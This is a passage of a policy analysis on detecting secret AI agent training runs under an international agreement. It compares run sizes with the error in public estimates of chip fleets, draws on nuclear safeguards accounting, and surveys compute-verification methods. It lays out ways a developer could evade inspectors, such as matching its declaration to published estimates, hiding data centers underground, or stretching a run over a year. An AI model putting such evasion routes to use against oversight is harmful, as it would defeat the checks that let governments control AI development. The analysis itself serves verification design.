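R1's base model was DeepSeek-V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.664 million H800 chip-hours for pretraining, 119,000 for extending the length of text the model could handle, and 5,000 for later training. The total is equivalent to running 1,290 H100e for 90 days. Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters active per token, took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

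According to Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, people often confuse R1's pretraining with its reinforcement learning. That confusion would be serious for an inspector, because a developer that already had the pretrained model, V3, could train R1 with 147,000 chip-hours, while one starting from nothing would need about 2.9 million, 20 times as many.

DeepSeek-V3 used unusually little compute, and the reference run is about 30 times as large. The table compares these examples. The FLOP figures for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3 come from counting operations, and those for the other reported runs assume 10% MFU. The table also includes the largest run in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), which trained an 8-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems.

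| Training | Chip-hours | H100e for 90 days | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, demonstration run | 480 (GB300) | 0.6 | At most 1.3 × 10^20 |
| Coding agent with 32 billion parameters | 4,096 (H100) | 1.9 | 1.5 × 10^21 |
| DeepSeek-R1, without its base model | 147,000 (H800) | 68 | 5 × 10^22 |
| Largest run by Khatri and colleagues | 100,000 (GB200) | 117 | 9 × 10^22 |
| INTELLECT-3, without its base model | Up to 737,000 (H200) | Up to 340 | 3 × 10^23 |
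| DeepSeek-V3, from scratch | 2.79M (H800) | 1,290 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Beam, reinforcement learning only | Over 6.4M (GB300) | Over 7,500 | 6 × 10^24 |
| Reference run | 70M (H100) | 32,500 | 10^26 |

The FLOP column is much less certain than the chip column. If R1's MFU was 3% instead of 10%, its training took only 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP.

### What the reported figures leave out

A published total usually covers only the runs that led to the finished model. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists about 53,000 H200 chip-hours, of which the final reinforcement learning run took 763. It states more clearly than most reports that its list excludes tests, discarded runs, retries, experimental branches and the compute used for translation. DeepSeek's total for R1 likewise excludes earlier experiments on A100s with a 30-billion-parameter model.

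SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* criticizes the widely repeated claim that DeepSeek-V3 cost $6 million. That figure covers only the chip-hours for one pretraining run, while SemiAnalysis believes that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware. One of the model's main innovations, a more efficient form of attention, took several months to develop. But the hardware is used for many projects, so the ratio of hardware spending to the cost of that run greatly overstates the cost of experiments for one model.

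Research papers allow a better comparison because some itemize all the compute used. Khatri and colleagues used over 400,000 GB200 chip-hours in total, about four times as many as their largest run used. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used about 61,000 H100 chip-hours in total. Its largest run was part of a set of experiments that used 5,000, so the whole study used at least 12 times as much compute as that run. Both studies set out to compare many training methods, so a developer that only wanted one working agent could manage with fewer experiments.

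The smaller items vary:

- **Failed runs:** in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, failures, pilots and the search for good settings took about 1,000 of the original 48,000 chip-hours.
- **Data generation:** the same study used another 3,500 chip-hours to generate tasks and environments, plus $2,800 for access to other companies' models.
- **Evaluation:** *More Methods, Better Agents?* (2026) records 1,515 chip-hours for testing models during training, which added 14% to the 10,581 spent on the training itself.
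- **Preparatory training:** for one of its experiments with tool use, *Correctness vs Efficiency* needed two rounds of reinforcement learning and two of fine-tuning before the main runs could start. Each preparatory round of reinforcement learning took about as long as a main run.

Training environments also need ordinary computers. Agents edit software and run commands in sandboxes, which are isolated environments that keep mistakes from spreading. Senghaas and colleagues ran more than 4,000 sandboxes at once for coding problems. Most of that work doesn't need AI chips, so a count in H100e doesn't include it.

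If experiments and preparation multiplied the compute needed by four, a project the size of R1 would need about 270 H100e for 90 days, and one the size of the reference run would need 130,000 H100e. Not all of that work would have to be secret, though. A developer may legitimately use reinforcement learning to make a tool better at mathematics or programming, and much of what it learns about training methods would carry over to agents. It could also use published software, such as Prime Intellect's training code and environments or the script for the GLM-5.2 run. The work it had to hide could therefore take only a little more compute than the final run.

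### Limits in proposed agreements

The limits in proposed international agreements are another guide to how much training is enough to matter. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four such proposals. The strictest was drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI.

| Proposal | Ban on training above | H100e for 90 days at 40% MFU | Lower tier |
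|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute draft | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for post-training | 325; 33 | Monitoring above 10^22 |
| *Building the Pause Button* | 10^25 FLOP | 3,250 | None listed |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 325,000 | License above 10^25 |
| *Keep The Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 325,000 | License above 10^25 |

The separate limit for post-training, which covers everything after pretraining, matters most for agents built on existing models. It isn't clear whether R1's training would have exceeded this limit of 10^23 FLOP. Its 147,000 H800 chip-hours would amount to 5.2 × 10^23 FLOP at the chips' full rated 16-bit speed, so it would have exceeded the limit only if its average MFU was above 19%. An MFU that high seems unlikely for reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek didn't publish the figure. A limit in chip-hours would avoid the need to estimate MFU, but it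 would have to change as chips improved.

The draft also requires monitoring of any group of more than 16 H100s. At 40% MFU, the largest group exempt from this rule, 16 H100s, would take six months to reach 10^23 FLOP and five years to reach 10^24, so the two rules work well together.

*Keep The Future Human* and *A Narrow Path* also limit computing speed. *Keep The Future Human* sets a maximum of 10^20 FLOP per second, which is about 101,000 H100s at their 16-bit rated speed. At 40% MFU, a cluster of that size would take 289 days to reach 10^27 FLOP. *A Narrow Path* allows a tenth of that speed, so the same run would take nearly eight years. In practice, its speed limit is much stricter than its limit on total training compute.

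These proposals address dangerous AI in general, which helps explain why their limits differ by a factor of 1,000. A ban at 10^27 FLOP would allow every run in the earlier table whose size was disclosed, including Beam's. It would stop some projects to build a new and much more capable model, but a developer could turn an existing model into an agent using far less compute than the limit. A tool-only commitment therefore needs both a limit on compute and a rule about what developers train their models to do.

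### Will the run get smaller or larger?

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for dangerous capabilities, so a compute limit has to fall over time to keep covering those capabilities. Scher and Thiergart list the same trend among the main difficulties for verification, along with training methods that let many small clusters work together.

Some recent agent training runs used little compute. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes a research agent whose reinforcement learning took 750 A100 chip-hours, about a thirteenth as many as the earlier DR Tulu. More detailed grading gave the model more to learn from in each attempt, so it needed 140 training steps instead of 1,900. *OpenSeeker-v2* (2026) added no reinforcement learning. It made a search agent by fine-tuning an open model, which uses 3 billion parameters per token, on 10,600 examples. Even if every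 example had filled the model's limit of about 256,000 tokens, one pass through them would take less than 5 × 10^19 FLOP.

Both projects built agents for searching and research, not general agents that could work alone for days. OpenSeeker-v2 also started from a model that another developer had trained to reason, and the FLOP figure excludes the compute used to produce the examples. Some of the apparent saving therefore comes from work that someone else had already done.

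Frontier developers have been using more compute for reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues report that it rose more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3 models. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the model's reinforcement learning budget was more than 10% of its pretraining cost, compared with about 4% for R1-Zero, and that performance kept improving as the budget grew. INTELLECT-3's scores were also still rising when its training ended. xAI made its training six times as efficient for Grok 4 but still used over ten times as much compute.

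More compute doesn't help indefinitely, however. Khatri and colleagues found that a model's success rate, R, follows a curve that levels off as training compute, C, increases:

*(R − R₀) ÷ (A − R₀) = 1 ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)*

R₀ is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, reaching 90% of the gain takes 9 times C_mid, and reaching 99% takes 99 times. In the experiments, a larger model had a higher ceiling. A hidden project with a small model might therefore stall no matter how long it ran, while a frontier developer could start with a model that had a high ceiling. The curve comes from mathematics and programming problems, so it may not describe long agent tasks as well.

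The two trends are compatible because reaching a fixed level of ability takes less compute over time, while matching the best current agents takes more. If a commitment forbids any general, autonomous agent above a fixed level of ability, inspectors should plan for the smallest run that could produce such an agent to shrink. For example, if the compute needed fell by a factor of three every year, an agent that took the reference run's 32,500 H100e today would take about 1,200 in three years. A developer that broke the commitment in order to get ahead of its competitors would probably want a much larger run than that minimum.

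## Comparing the error with the secret run

For each of the five big developers, the uncertainty in the estimated fleet at the end of 2025 is larger than the about 32,500 H100e that the reference run would occupy for 90 days. The table uses Epoch AI's medians and 90% intervals. The last column shows half the width of each interval divided by the size of the run.

| Developer | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Half the width (H100e) | Half-width ÷ reference run |
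|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 467,000 | 14 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 771,000 | 24 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 438,000 | 13–14 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 516,000 | 16 |
| SpaceXAI | 635,000 | 587,000–787,000 | 100,000 | 3 |

The run would take about 2% of OpenAI's fleet. If OpenAI had 1,743,000 H100e and declared all but the 32,500 working on the secret project, it would declare 1,710,500. An estimate with a range of 1.25 million to 2.19 million is too imprecise to distinguish those two totals.

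SpaceXAI has by far the lowest ratio, but its narrow interval depends on the company's own chip counts being honest.

### Larger and smaller runs

A run of 10^27 FLOP would need 325,000 H100e at 40% MFU, which is 19% of OpenAI's fleet and 51% of SpaceXAI's. The half-width of the interval is still 1.4 times the size of the run for OpenAI, 1.3 times for Anthropic, 1.6 times for Meta's lab and 2.4 times for DeepMind, but only 0.3 times for SpaceXAI.

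A run of 10^24 FLOP needs 325 H100e. The half-width of the error bar for OpenAI is more than 1,400 times that, and even for SpaceXAI it is about 300 times. Agent training on the scale of DeepSeek-R1's needs even less, at 68 H100e for 90 days.

Inefficient training makes a secret run easier to notice. At 10% MFU, which is plausible for reinforcement learning, 10^26 FLOP would take 130,000 H100e. The half-width of OpenAI's error bar would then be 3.6 times the size of the run, and SpaceXAI's would be slightly smaller than the run.

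Fleets have also grown a lot since these estimates. Epoch AI expects OpenAI's compute to more than triple during 2026. If it exactly tripled and the percentage error stayed the same, the half-width would be 1.4 million H100e, or 43 reference runs. Amazon's Indiana campus alone added around 200,000 H100e for Anthropic in the first half of 2026, enough for six reference runs.

If better algorithms also cut the compute needed for a dangerous agent to a third, OpenAI's ratio would rise from 14 to about 130. The ratio wouldn't change if the forbidden run grew as fast as the fleet.

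### How much would have to be missing

The half-width shows that the run is small compared with the error, but an inspector needs a rule for when to raise an alarm. The simplest check is a balance, in which the inspector subtracts the number of chips the developer declared from the estimate and investigates if the difference is too large.

If the declaration is complete, the difference is the error in the estimate, which averages zero and has a standard deviation of σ. To limit false alarms to 5%, the inspector raises an alarm only when the difference is above 1.645σ.

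Now suppose the developer left M chips out of its declaration. The difference averages M instead of zero. For it to exceed the alarm threshold 95% of the time, M has to be another 1.645σ above that threshold:

*M = 1.645σ + 1.645σ = 3.29σ*

A 90% interval is also 3.29 standard deviations wide, so the smallest amount an inspector could reliably detect is the full width of the interval. For OpenAI, that is 934,000 H100e, over half the fleet and enough for 29 reference runs.

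The next table applies the test to each developer and gives the chance of an alarm if the developer hid a run of 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP at 40% MFU. The calculation assumes errors follow a bell curve, so the figures for SpaceXAI, whose interval is lopsided, are rough.

| Developer | Smallest reliably detectable amount (H100e) | In reference runs | Chance of an alarm, 10^26 FLOP hidden | Chance of an alarm, 10^27 FLOP hidden |
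|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 934,000 | 29 | 6% | 31% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,541,000 | 47 | 6% | 17% |
| Anthropic | 875,000 | 27 | 6% | 34% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1,032,000 | 32 | 6% | 27% |
| SpaceXAI | 200,000 | 6 | 13% | Over 99% |

An honest developer would set off the alarm 5% of the time, so a 6% probability of catching the reference run is practically no better than chance.

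Treating the error as a factor, as earlier sections did, changes the result somewhat. OpenAI's true fleet would have to be about 1.75 times the declared one for the gap to be reliably detected. With a true fleet of 1.74 million H100e, OpenAI could declare 1 million and leave 740,000 undeclared, which is still enough for 23 reference runs.

A more lenient standard doesn't help enough. If inspectors accepted a 20% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, the smallest amount they could detect at OpenAI would fall to about 480,000 H100e, or 15 runs. They would also have many more false alarms to investigate. Even at a 5% rate, checking five honest developers every quarter would produce about one false alarm a year.

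An analyst could reliably catch the reference run only if the standard error were below 32,500 ÷ 3.29, or about 9,900 H100e. That is less than 0.6% of OpenAI's fleet, while the current error is about 16%. Even if the analyst knew everything else exactly, rounding could still hide the run, because it could shift OpenAI's power figure by 50 MW, or about 45,000 H100e.

### What a yearly total does to a 90-day run

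If the developer declares chip-hours for a whole year, a 90-day run is even harder to find. The reference run's 70 million chip-hours would be 0.9% of the nearly 8 billion that OpenAI had available in 2025.

With the same 16% error, the smallest amount analysts could reliably detect would be about 4.2 billion chip-hours, or 60 reference runs. The standard error would have to fall below 0.3% for them to detect a single reference run. The real error is probably larger than 16%, because a yearly total also depends on how the fleet grew between the dates for which analysts have figures.

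A secret run is even harder to detect from totals in FLOP. The error calculated earlier for OpenAI's operations was a factor of 1.75 in either direction, so the company would have to do about three times as much computation as it declared before the test could reliably detect the excess.

### The same test in nuclear plants

Nuclear inspectors have long faced this problem. A reprocessing plant dissolves used reactor fuel and separates out the plutonium, some of which could go missing along the way. Shoman (2024), in *MAPIT User's Guide*, a manual for accounting software from Sandia National Laboratories, gives the balance for such a plant:

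*Material unaccounted for = inputs − outputs − increase in inventory*

The result would be zero if measurements were perfect and no plutonium had been lost or stolen. Measurements of liquids and powders always have some error, so the result is never zero, and inspectors have to decide how large a shortfall is suspicious.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) wants to be able to detect the loss of 8 kg of plutonium. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA calls this a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an advisory group proposed the numerical goals in 1977 as provisional guidelines, not requirements.

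The formula for the smallest loss that inspectors can expect to detect appears in Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*:

*Detectable loss = 3.29 × relative measurement error × plutonium processed between inventories*

The 3.29 comes from the same 5% false-alarm rate and 95% confidence. Lyman cites a 1990 estimate by Marvin Miller of MIT for the large plant at Rokkasho in Japan. With a measurement error of 1% and one inventory a year, the detectable loss would be 246 kg, or about 31 significant quantities.

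That is close to OpenAI's 29 reference runs, but for a different reason. The plutonium measurements have an error of 1%, compared with 16% for the compute estimate. But 8 kg is only about 0.1% of the plutonium that Rokkasho was designed to process in a year, while the reference run is about 2% of OpenAI's fleet.

Lyman reports that the IAEA once used a relaxed standard based on what its measurements could achieve, and later apparently dropped it. Lyman thinks dropping the standard could be a way to hide how poor the measurements were. As of 2005, Lyman had seen no report claiming that Rokkasho could meet the 8 kg goal.

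Large discrepancies have often led to long disputes. By 1994, a fuel fabrication plant at Tokai in Japan had 69 kg of plutonium unaccounted for, apparently because powder had stuck to its equipment. The operator spent $100 million removing and replacing equipment, and got the figure below 10 kg in late 1996. In 2003, Japan admitted a cumulative shortfall of 206 kg at a reprocessing plant on the same site. A few months later, it revised the shortfall to 59 kg and attributed the difference to waste and radioactive decay.

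An inspector who asked a developer about 200,000 missing H100e should expect explanations of the same kind. The developer could say that the chips are spares, are still in their crates, or are running its models for a cloud partner that pays for them. Any of these could be true, and checking them would take time.

Nuclear inspectors use other checks besides the balance. The IAEA's glossary lists seals on containers, surveillance equipment, checks of a plant against its declared design, environmental samples, random inspections at short notice and access to other locations. Some of these can expose a theft too small to stand out in the accounts.

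The glossary also describes a way to defeat the balance, "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for), in which the operator takes an amount that could pass for measurement error. An AI developer could do this even more easily if analysts publish their estimates first. Suppose OpenAI had 2.0 million H100e. It could read the estimate of 1.74 million, declare that number, and hide 260,000 without creating a discrepancy. The detection test above assumes that the developer can't adjust its declaration to match the estimate, so inspectors should collect the declaration before they reveal their estimate.

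The comparison with plutonium is also too pessimistic in one respect, because chips can be counted. The IAEA distinguishes bulk material, such as powder and liquid, from items that inspectors can identify individually and count, such as fuel assemblies. Chips are items, and Shoman describes counting as the only kind of measurement that can be completely accurate. Outsiders have to treat chips like bulk material and estimate the quantity because they aren't allowed into the building to count them.

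### When a balance would work

A balance can catch a developer that hides a large part of its fleet. At 10% MFU, a run of 10^27 FLOP would take 1.3 million H100e, about three-quarters of what OpenAI had. A declaration that omitted those chips would almost certainly set off an alarm.

At 40% MFU, the run would probably not show up in the balance, but a project that big would be hard to keep secret inside the company. Epoch AI estimates that about 900,000 of OpenAI's H100e went to research and development, so the secret project would use more than a third of them. The reference run would use less than 4% of them.

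The test also works better for small developers, because the same percentage error amounts to fewer chips. With OpenAI's percentage error, inspectors could reliably detect the reference run at a developer with fewer than about 60,000 H100e, where the run would need over half the fleet.

Epoch AI estimates that SpaceXAI had 203,000 H100e at the end of 2024, with an interval of 171,000 to 237,000. Half the width of that interval was 33,000 H100e, almost exactly one reference run, because SpaceXAI's disclosures were precise. A year later, the half-width had tripled.

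But a small developer can break a commitment with a small run. Reflection AI's reinforcement learning for Beam used about 10,500 GB300s, or 26,600 H100e. For a fleet of that size, with OpenAI's percentage error, the smallest detectable amount would be about 14,000 H100e, roughly 200 times what DeepSeek-R1's training would have needed if spread over 90 days. The balance would rule out a secret frontier model but not a secret agent built on an existing model.

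### Repeating the estimate

Inspectors could repeat the estimate every quarter and average the results, but this reduces only some of the error. The error model that Shoman describes separates two kinds:

*Measured value = true value × (1 + random error + systematic error)*

Averaging repeated measurements reduces random error, which differs each time, but not systematic error, which stays the same. A badly calibrated instrument, for example, causes systematic error.

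Most of the error in the estimate of OpenAI's compute looks systematic. If "1.9 GW" meant facility power, the next figure probably will too, and an analyst who assumes too little power for network switches will make the same mistake next quarter. Rounding, the smallest of the five errors in the error budget, is the only one that clearly changes with each disclosure.

Suppose random error made up half of the variance, which is a generous assumption. Averaging four estimates would then reduce the standard error from 16% to 13%, and averaging an unlimited number would reduce it to 11.5%. Even then, the smallest detectable amount would be over 600,000 H100e.

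Systematic error mostly cancels when inspectors look for changes. If the estimate is 10% above the declaration for several quarters and then jumps to 30% above, something has probably happened. But inspectors could notice the 2% change caused by the reference run only if the random error in each estimate were about 0.4% or less. A project that was already running at the first check would never appear as a change.

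Shorter accounting periods have similar limits. According to Lyman, Miller calculated that weekly inventories could reveal the sudden loss of 8 kg of plutonium at a large plant, but taking an inventory there requires about a week. Quarterly compute accounts would at least stop a yearly total from diluting a 90-day run, but a developer could then spread the run over a year.

Shoman cites work by Avenhaus and Jaech, who found that more frequent balances don't necessarily make a slow loss easier to detect and can sometimes make it harder. For a loss spread over a fixed period, their best test adds up all the balances, which gives the same answer as a single balance for the whole period.

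### Sites nobody declared

Comparing a developer's declared compute with an estimate may not help at all if the developer has a secret data center. The estimate for OpenAI starts from the company's own power figure. If OpenAI left a site out of both that figure and its declaration, both totals would be too low by the same amount, and the difference between them would not change. Estimates from chip sales depend less on the developer's own figures, but they may count the hidden chips as someone else's.

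Inspectors would have to find the data center. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect unconcealed data centers above about 10 MW, which they equate with 10,000 H100 equivalents. They rely on a test by Joshua Clymer, whose image classifier recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size.

The main sign of a data center is its cooling equipment. A 10 MW data center can fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters and still need a row of cooling towers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. At 1,000 H100e, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel. At 100 H100e, the whole facility fits in a 12-meter container.

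Electricity records are also less useful for smaller data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, few enough to investigate one by one. Between 10,000 and 30,000 are above 0.1 MW. Even at 10 MW, a steady load could be a factory or a cryptocurrency mine, and the United States alone has at least 137 mining sites.

The reference run would be well above the limit for satellites. With the power figures used earlier and a PUE of 1.4, its 32,500 H100e would need about 38 MW in GB200s or 66 MW in H100s. Spread over a year, the same run would need about 9 MW in GB200s, just below the limit. Training like DeepSeek-R1's would fit in the container.

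*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists several ways to hide a data center, including building it underground, pumping its heat into a large body of water and putting it inside a power plant. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody can rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e hidden by such measures, although a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. The reference run falls within that range.

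Based on how many chips have no traceable owner, the largest hidden cluster could contain at most roughly a million chips. The 10,000 H100e figure rests on only one analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, and how well concealment works is very uncertain.

### Is the total worth checking?

Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that methods a state can use without another state's cooperation show the broad shape of that state's investments in computing and power. They think these methods are of limited use for verifying rules about particular computations, because outsiders can't reliably learn what the chips are doing.

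That criticism would apply even to a perfect estimate, because a ban on training agents prohibits particular computations. An estimate of total compute can at best show that the developer has no large group of undeclared chips.

Wasil and colleagues are more positive, though they also expect coarse energy measurements to detect only large violations. They call the methods that need no access a valuable starting point and recommend combining several imperfect methods so that one detects what another misses.

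The total seems worth keeping as a first check to the extent that it takes little extra work. Analysts already produce the estimates without asking anyone's permission. If a developer must declare a total that outsiders can roughly check, it can't safely leave out half its chips, and inspectors can use a discrepancy to decide where to look first.

A leak at Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, shows that even slow, imprecise accounts can reveal what other systems miss. A broken pipe released a solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium, and several of the plant's safety indicators weren't working. According to Lyman, the first sign of trouble came from the staff who kept the material accounts, about eight months after the leak began.

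People may read too much into a declaration that matches the estimate. Even if OpenAI's declaration had exactly matched the central estimate for the end of 2025, up to about 440,000 H100e could plausibly have been missing from it, enough for 13 reference runs. An inspector who reports finding no discrepancy should also publish how much compute could still be missing.

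## Which measurements would shrink the error

Companies already record much of what outsiders have to estimate. A cloud company has to know which chips it owns and who is renting them, and scheduling software has to track which chips each job gets. The table lists the records that would replace the estimates, ordered by the largest error each would remove. The error sizes come from the intervals in earlier sections.

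| Record | Error it removes | Size, either way | What stays uncertain | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job-scheduler logs that include each job's speed | MFU and occupancy | 1.6 times and 1.2 times | What the jobs were for | Developers |
| Internal allocation records | Lab's share of its parent's chips | 1.45 times (Google DeepMind), 1.57 times (Meta's lab) | How many chips the parent has running | Google and Meta |
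| Metered power by building | Meaning and accuracy of a gigawatt figure | 1.26 times (OpenAI), 1.38 times (Anthropic) | Which chips draw the power, and how busy they are | Data center operators and utilities |
| Chip inventory by serial number | Number and type of chips | 1.17 times (Google), 1.32 times (OpenAI) | Whether the chips are running, and for whom | Chip owners, with manufacturers confirming deliveries |
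| Contracts with quantities and prices | Price per chip-hour | 1.3 times (Anthropic, 2024) | Whether the developer used the chips or sublet them | Developers and cloud companies |
| Installation dates | Share of chips running | 1.21 times (Meta), 1.26 times (Google) | Breakdowns and retirements | Data center operators |

The best record to ask for depends on the question. Scheduler logs rank first because MFU is so uncertain, but MFU only matters for estimating how many operations the chips performed.

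For labs inside larger companies, knowing two percentages would remove most of the error. If Google disclosed what share of its chips is running and what share of those DeepMind gets, the error in the estimate of DeepMind's fleet would fall from a factor of 1.59 to 1.17, even if Google didn't reveal how many chips it owns.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so their inventories would have to come largely from the cloud companies. Serial numbers are more useful than totals because they show when two companies report the same chip. They would have revealed Epoch AI's double counting of Oracle's chips, which added about 1 million H100e to the world total. Inspectors could also compare the serial numbers with the manufacturers' deliveries to find unreported chips.

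Contracts help most when they state a quantity. SpaceX's deal with Google covers 110,000 GPUs, so an analyst doesn't have to estimate the number from a rental price and only needs to find out which type of GPU they are.

### A worked example

The public estimate of the operations OpenAI's fleet performed at the end of 2025 has an error of a factor of 1.75 in either direction. The example below adds records to that estimate one at a time. OpenAI hasn't released any of these records, so their values are assumed. The starting ranges of 70–95% for occupancy and 20–50% for MFU are also assumed.

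The inventory comes first, with an assumed error of 1% for chips that broke or moved after the count. Next come power meters on the computing equipment. With a known set of chips, an analyst can estimate occupancy from the average draw:

*Occupancy = (metered power − idle power) ÷ (busy power − idle power)*

Suppose the meters show 65% of rated power. Newkirk and colleagues measured an idle server drawing 18%. Suppose also that a busy server draws 70–80%, a range that brackets their results for the longer language-model training tests. Occupancy is then between 76% and 90%, compared with 70–95% before.

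Scheduler logs replace that estimate with a record of when each chip had a job, again with an assumed error of 1%. Finally, adding the speed of each job, for example in tokens per second, and the model's size lets the analyst count operations instead of assuming an MFU. The assumed error here is 10%, about the gap between the two methods for Reflection AI's Beam.

| Records available | Error in chip-hours used | Error in operations |
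|---|---|---|
| Public estimates only | 1.38 times | 1.75 times |
| Plus chip inventory | 1.17 times | 1.62 times |
| Plus metered power | 1.09 times | 1.60 times |
| Plus scheduler logs | 1.01 times | 1.58 times |
| Plus the speed of each job | 1.01 times | 1.10 times |

An inspector who works in chip-hours gets nearly all the reduction in error from the inventory and the scheduler logs, while one who works in FLOP gets very little until the last step. This is another reason to write a declaration in chip-hours.

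Even the 1% errors are slightly too large to detect the reference run reliably. Together they give a standard error of about 12,000 H100e, and reliable detection requires a standard error of at most about 9,900 H100e, or 0.6% of the fleet. The smallest reliably detectable project would be about 40,000 H100e. If both errors were 0.5%, that minimum would fall to about 20,000 H100e, and the run could be reliably detected.

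### Why an exact chip count isn't enough

An inventory is very useful for showing that no chips are missing from the declaration, but it doesn't show what the chips did. The reference run would take 1.9% of OpenAI's fleet, so it would raise occupancy by about two percentage points if it used otherwise idle chips. Ordinary use varies much more than that. During Beam's pretraining, the share of time spent on useful steps rose from 73% to 92% as engineers fixed problems. A change that large across OpenAI's fleet would be equivalent to 333,000 H100e, or ten reference runs.

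Power meters have the same problem. The chips in the reference run have a rated draw of 36 MW, at about 1,120 W per H100e, and would use about 21 MW more when training than when idle. If the average busy server elsewhere in the fleet went from 75% to 76% of its rated power, perhaps because the mix of jobs changed, the fleet's total draw would rise by 16 MW.

A complete job log would account for the compute used but would not settle how to classify it. An entry might record that 5,000 chips ran reinforcement learning on programming tasks for three weeks. The developer could have been training a coding tool or an autonomous agent, and an inspector would have to look at the tasks, the training data and the resulting model to tell which.

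### Compute accounting

Proposals for verifying international agreements aim to connect the number of chips to the work the chips do. In the approach Baker and colleagues call AI compute accounting, inspectors try to match all large-scale use of AI chips to permitted activities. They chose to track chips rather than electricity, which has many other uses, or data and algorithms, which take up very little physical space.

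Companies would confidentially declare the large clusters they own and what they use them for. Declarations of use would include models, training code, data and hardware utilization. Inspectors would then check that the declared work happened as described and followed the rules, that known data centers did no other large-scale work, and that nobody had an undeclared cluster.

The table shows what the main methods measure and how ready they are, based on Baker and colleagues and on Scher and Thiergart.

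| Method | What it measures | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Number of chips in a data center, and whether they stay there | Usable now, if inspectors can enter |
| Location checks on the chip | Response times to servers around the world, which indicate where the chip is | Needs new chips or an added processor, and probably better chip security |
| Power meters plus repeated jobs | Whether declared jobs can be reproduced and add up to the expected total | Needs sensors, secure test clusters and more research |
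| Network taps | Data that chips exchange | Needs development, though some versions could fit existing hardware |
| Logs made by the chip | Traces of the chip's activity | Unsolved technical problems, and some chips may need replacing |
| Interviews and whistleblower programs | What employees know | Needs little preparation, but effectiveness is unclear |

Baker and colleagues' list of open problems includes finding a way to estimate, from a job and a description of the cluster, the best achievable MFU and the power the job should draw. They expect logs made by the chips to eventually leave the smallest margins of error, but those are also among the hardest to build.

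They also cover only the use of thousands of chips for several months. That includes the reference run but not agent training on the scale of DeepSeek-R1's.

Scher and Thiergart describe two options that depend less on reading a developer's logs. One puts a secure processor beside each AI chip to save snapshots of the chip's memory, which could then be compared with the declared job. They thought one version could be designed and tested in under two years and then added to existing chips. The other limits how fast data can flow in and out of a group of, say, 128 chips, so that the group can deliver text to users but can't efficiently join a large training run. This option requires no access to the developer's code and only minor changes to existing technology. It suits a rule about very large runs but is a poor fit for a tool-only commitment, because agent training can take so few chips.

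Harack and colleagues rate rules about data center computation as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. Their scheme requires special-purpose hardware in the data centers and a separate facility that both sides have checked, where they can test declared work without exposing it. The forecast depends on governments funding the work, so it doesn't give a date by which verification will be possible.

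### Checking samples instead of totals

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya expects that aggregate figures such as total training FLOP won't be enough to catch covert development. The proposed system would record the data passing between chips and keep the records on site. Inspectors would receive only hashes, short codes that let them confirm later that nobody has changed a record. They could then pick records at random and have the jobs behind them rerun in a secure environment.

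Sampling avoids much of the precision problem. Suppose an inspector picks a chip and an hour at random and checks whether the chip was doing its declared job. If a secret project uses a share *f* of the fleet's chip-hours, the chance of finding it in *n* checks is:

*1 − (1 − f)^n*

If a project uses 2% of the fleet, 149 checks give a 95% chance of finding it. A project the size of R1's training would use about 0.004% of OpenAI's chip-hours over 90 days, and would take about 77,000 checks to find with the same probability. Cankaya expects an automated system to screen millions of jobs a day, so that many checks should be feasible.

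This calculation assumes that every check gives the right answer and that the inventory is complete, so the chips would still need to be counted. Real checks would also produce false alarms. Cankaya notes that a mismatch could come from a random hardware error or a mistake in the evaluation software. The system would need testing to learn how often that happens, and an agreed procedure for investigating mismatches.

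### What outsiders can see today

Securities filings are the most reliable public source of accounting figures, and they remove most of the error in estimates of a developer's spending. For Anthropic at the end of 2024, knowing the spending rate exactly would reduce the error in the estimate of its fleet from a factor of 1.4 to a factor of 1.3. The remaining error comes from uncertainty about the price per chip-hour. The filings discussed in earlier sections don't include chip inventories or job logs.

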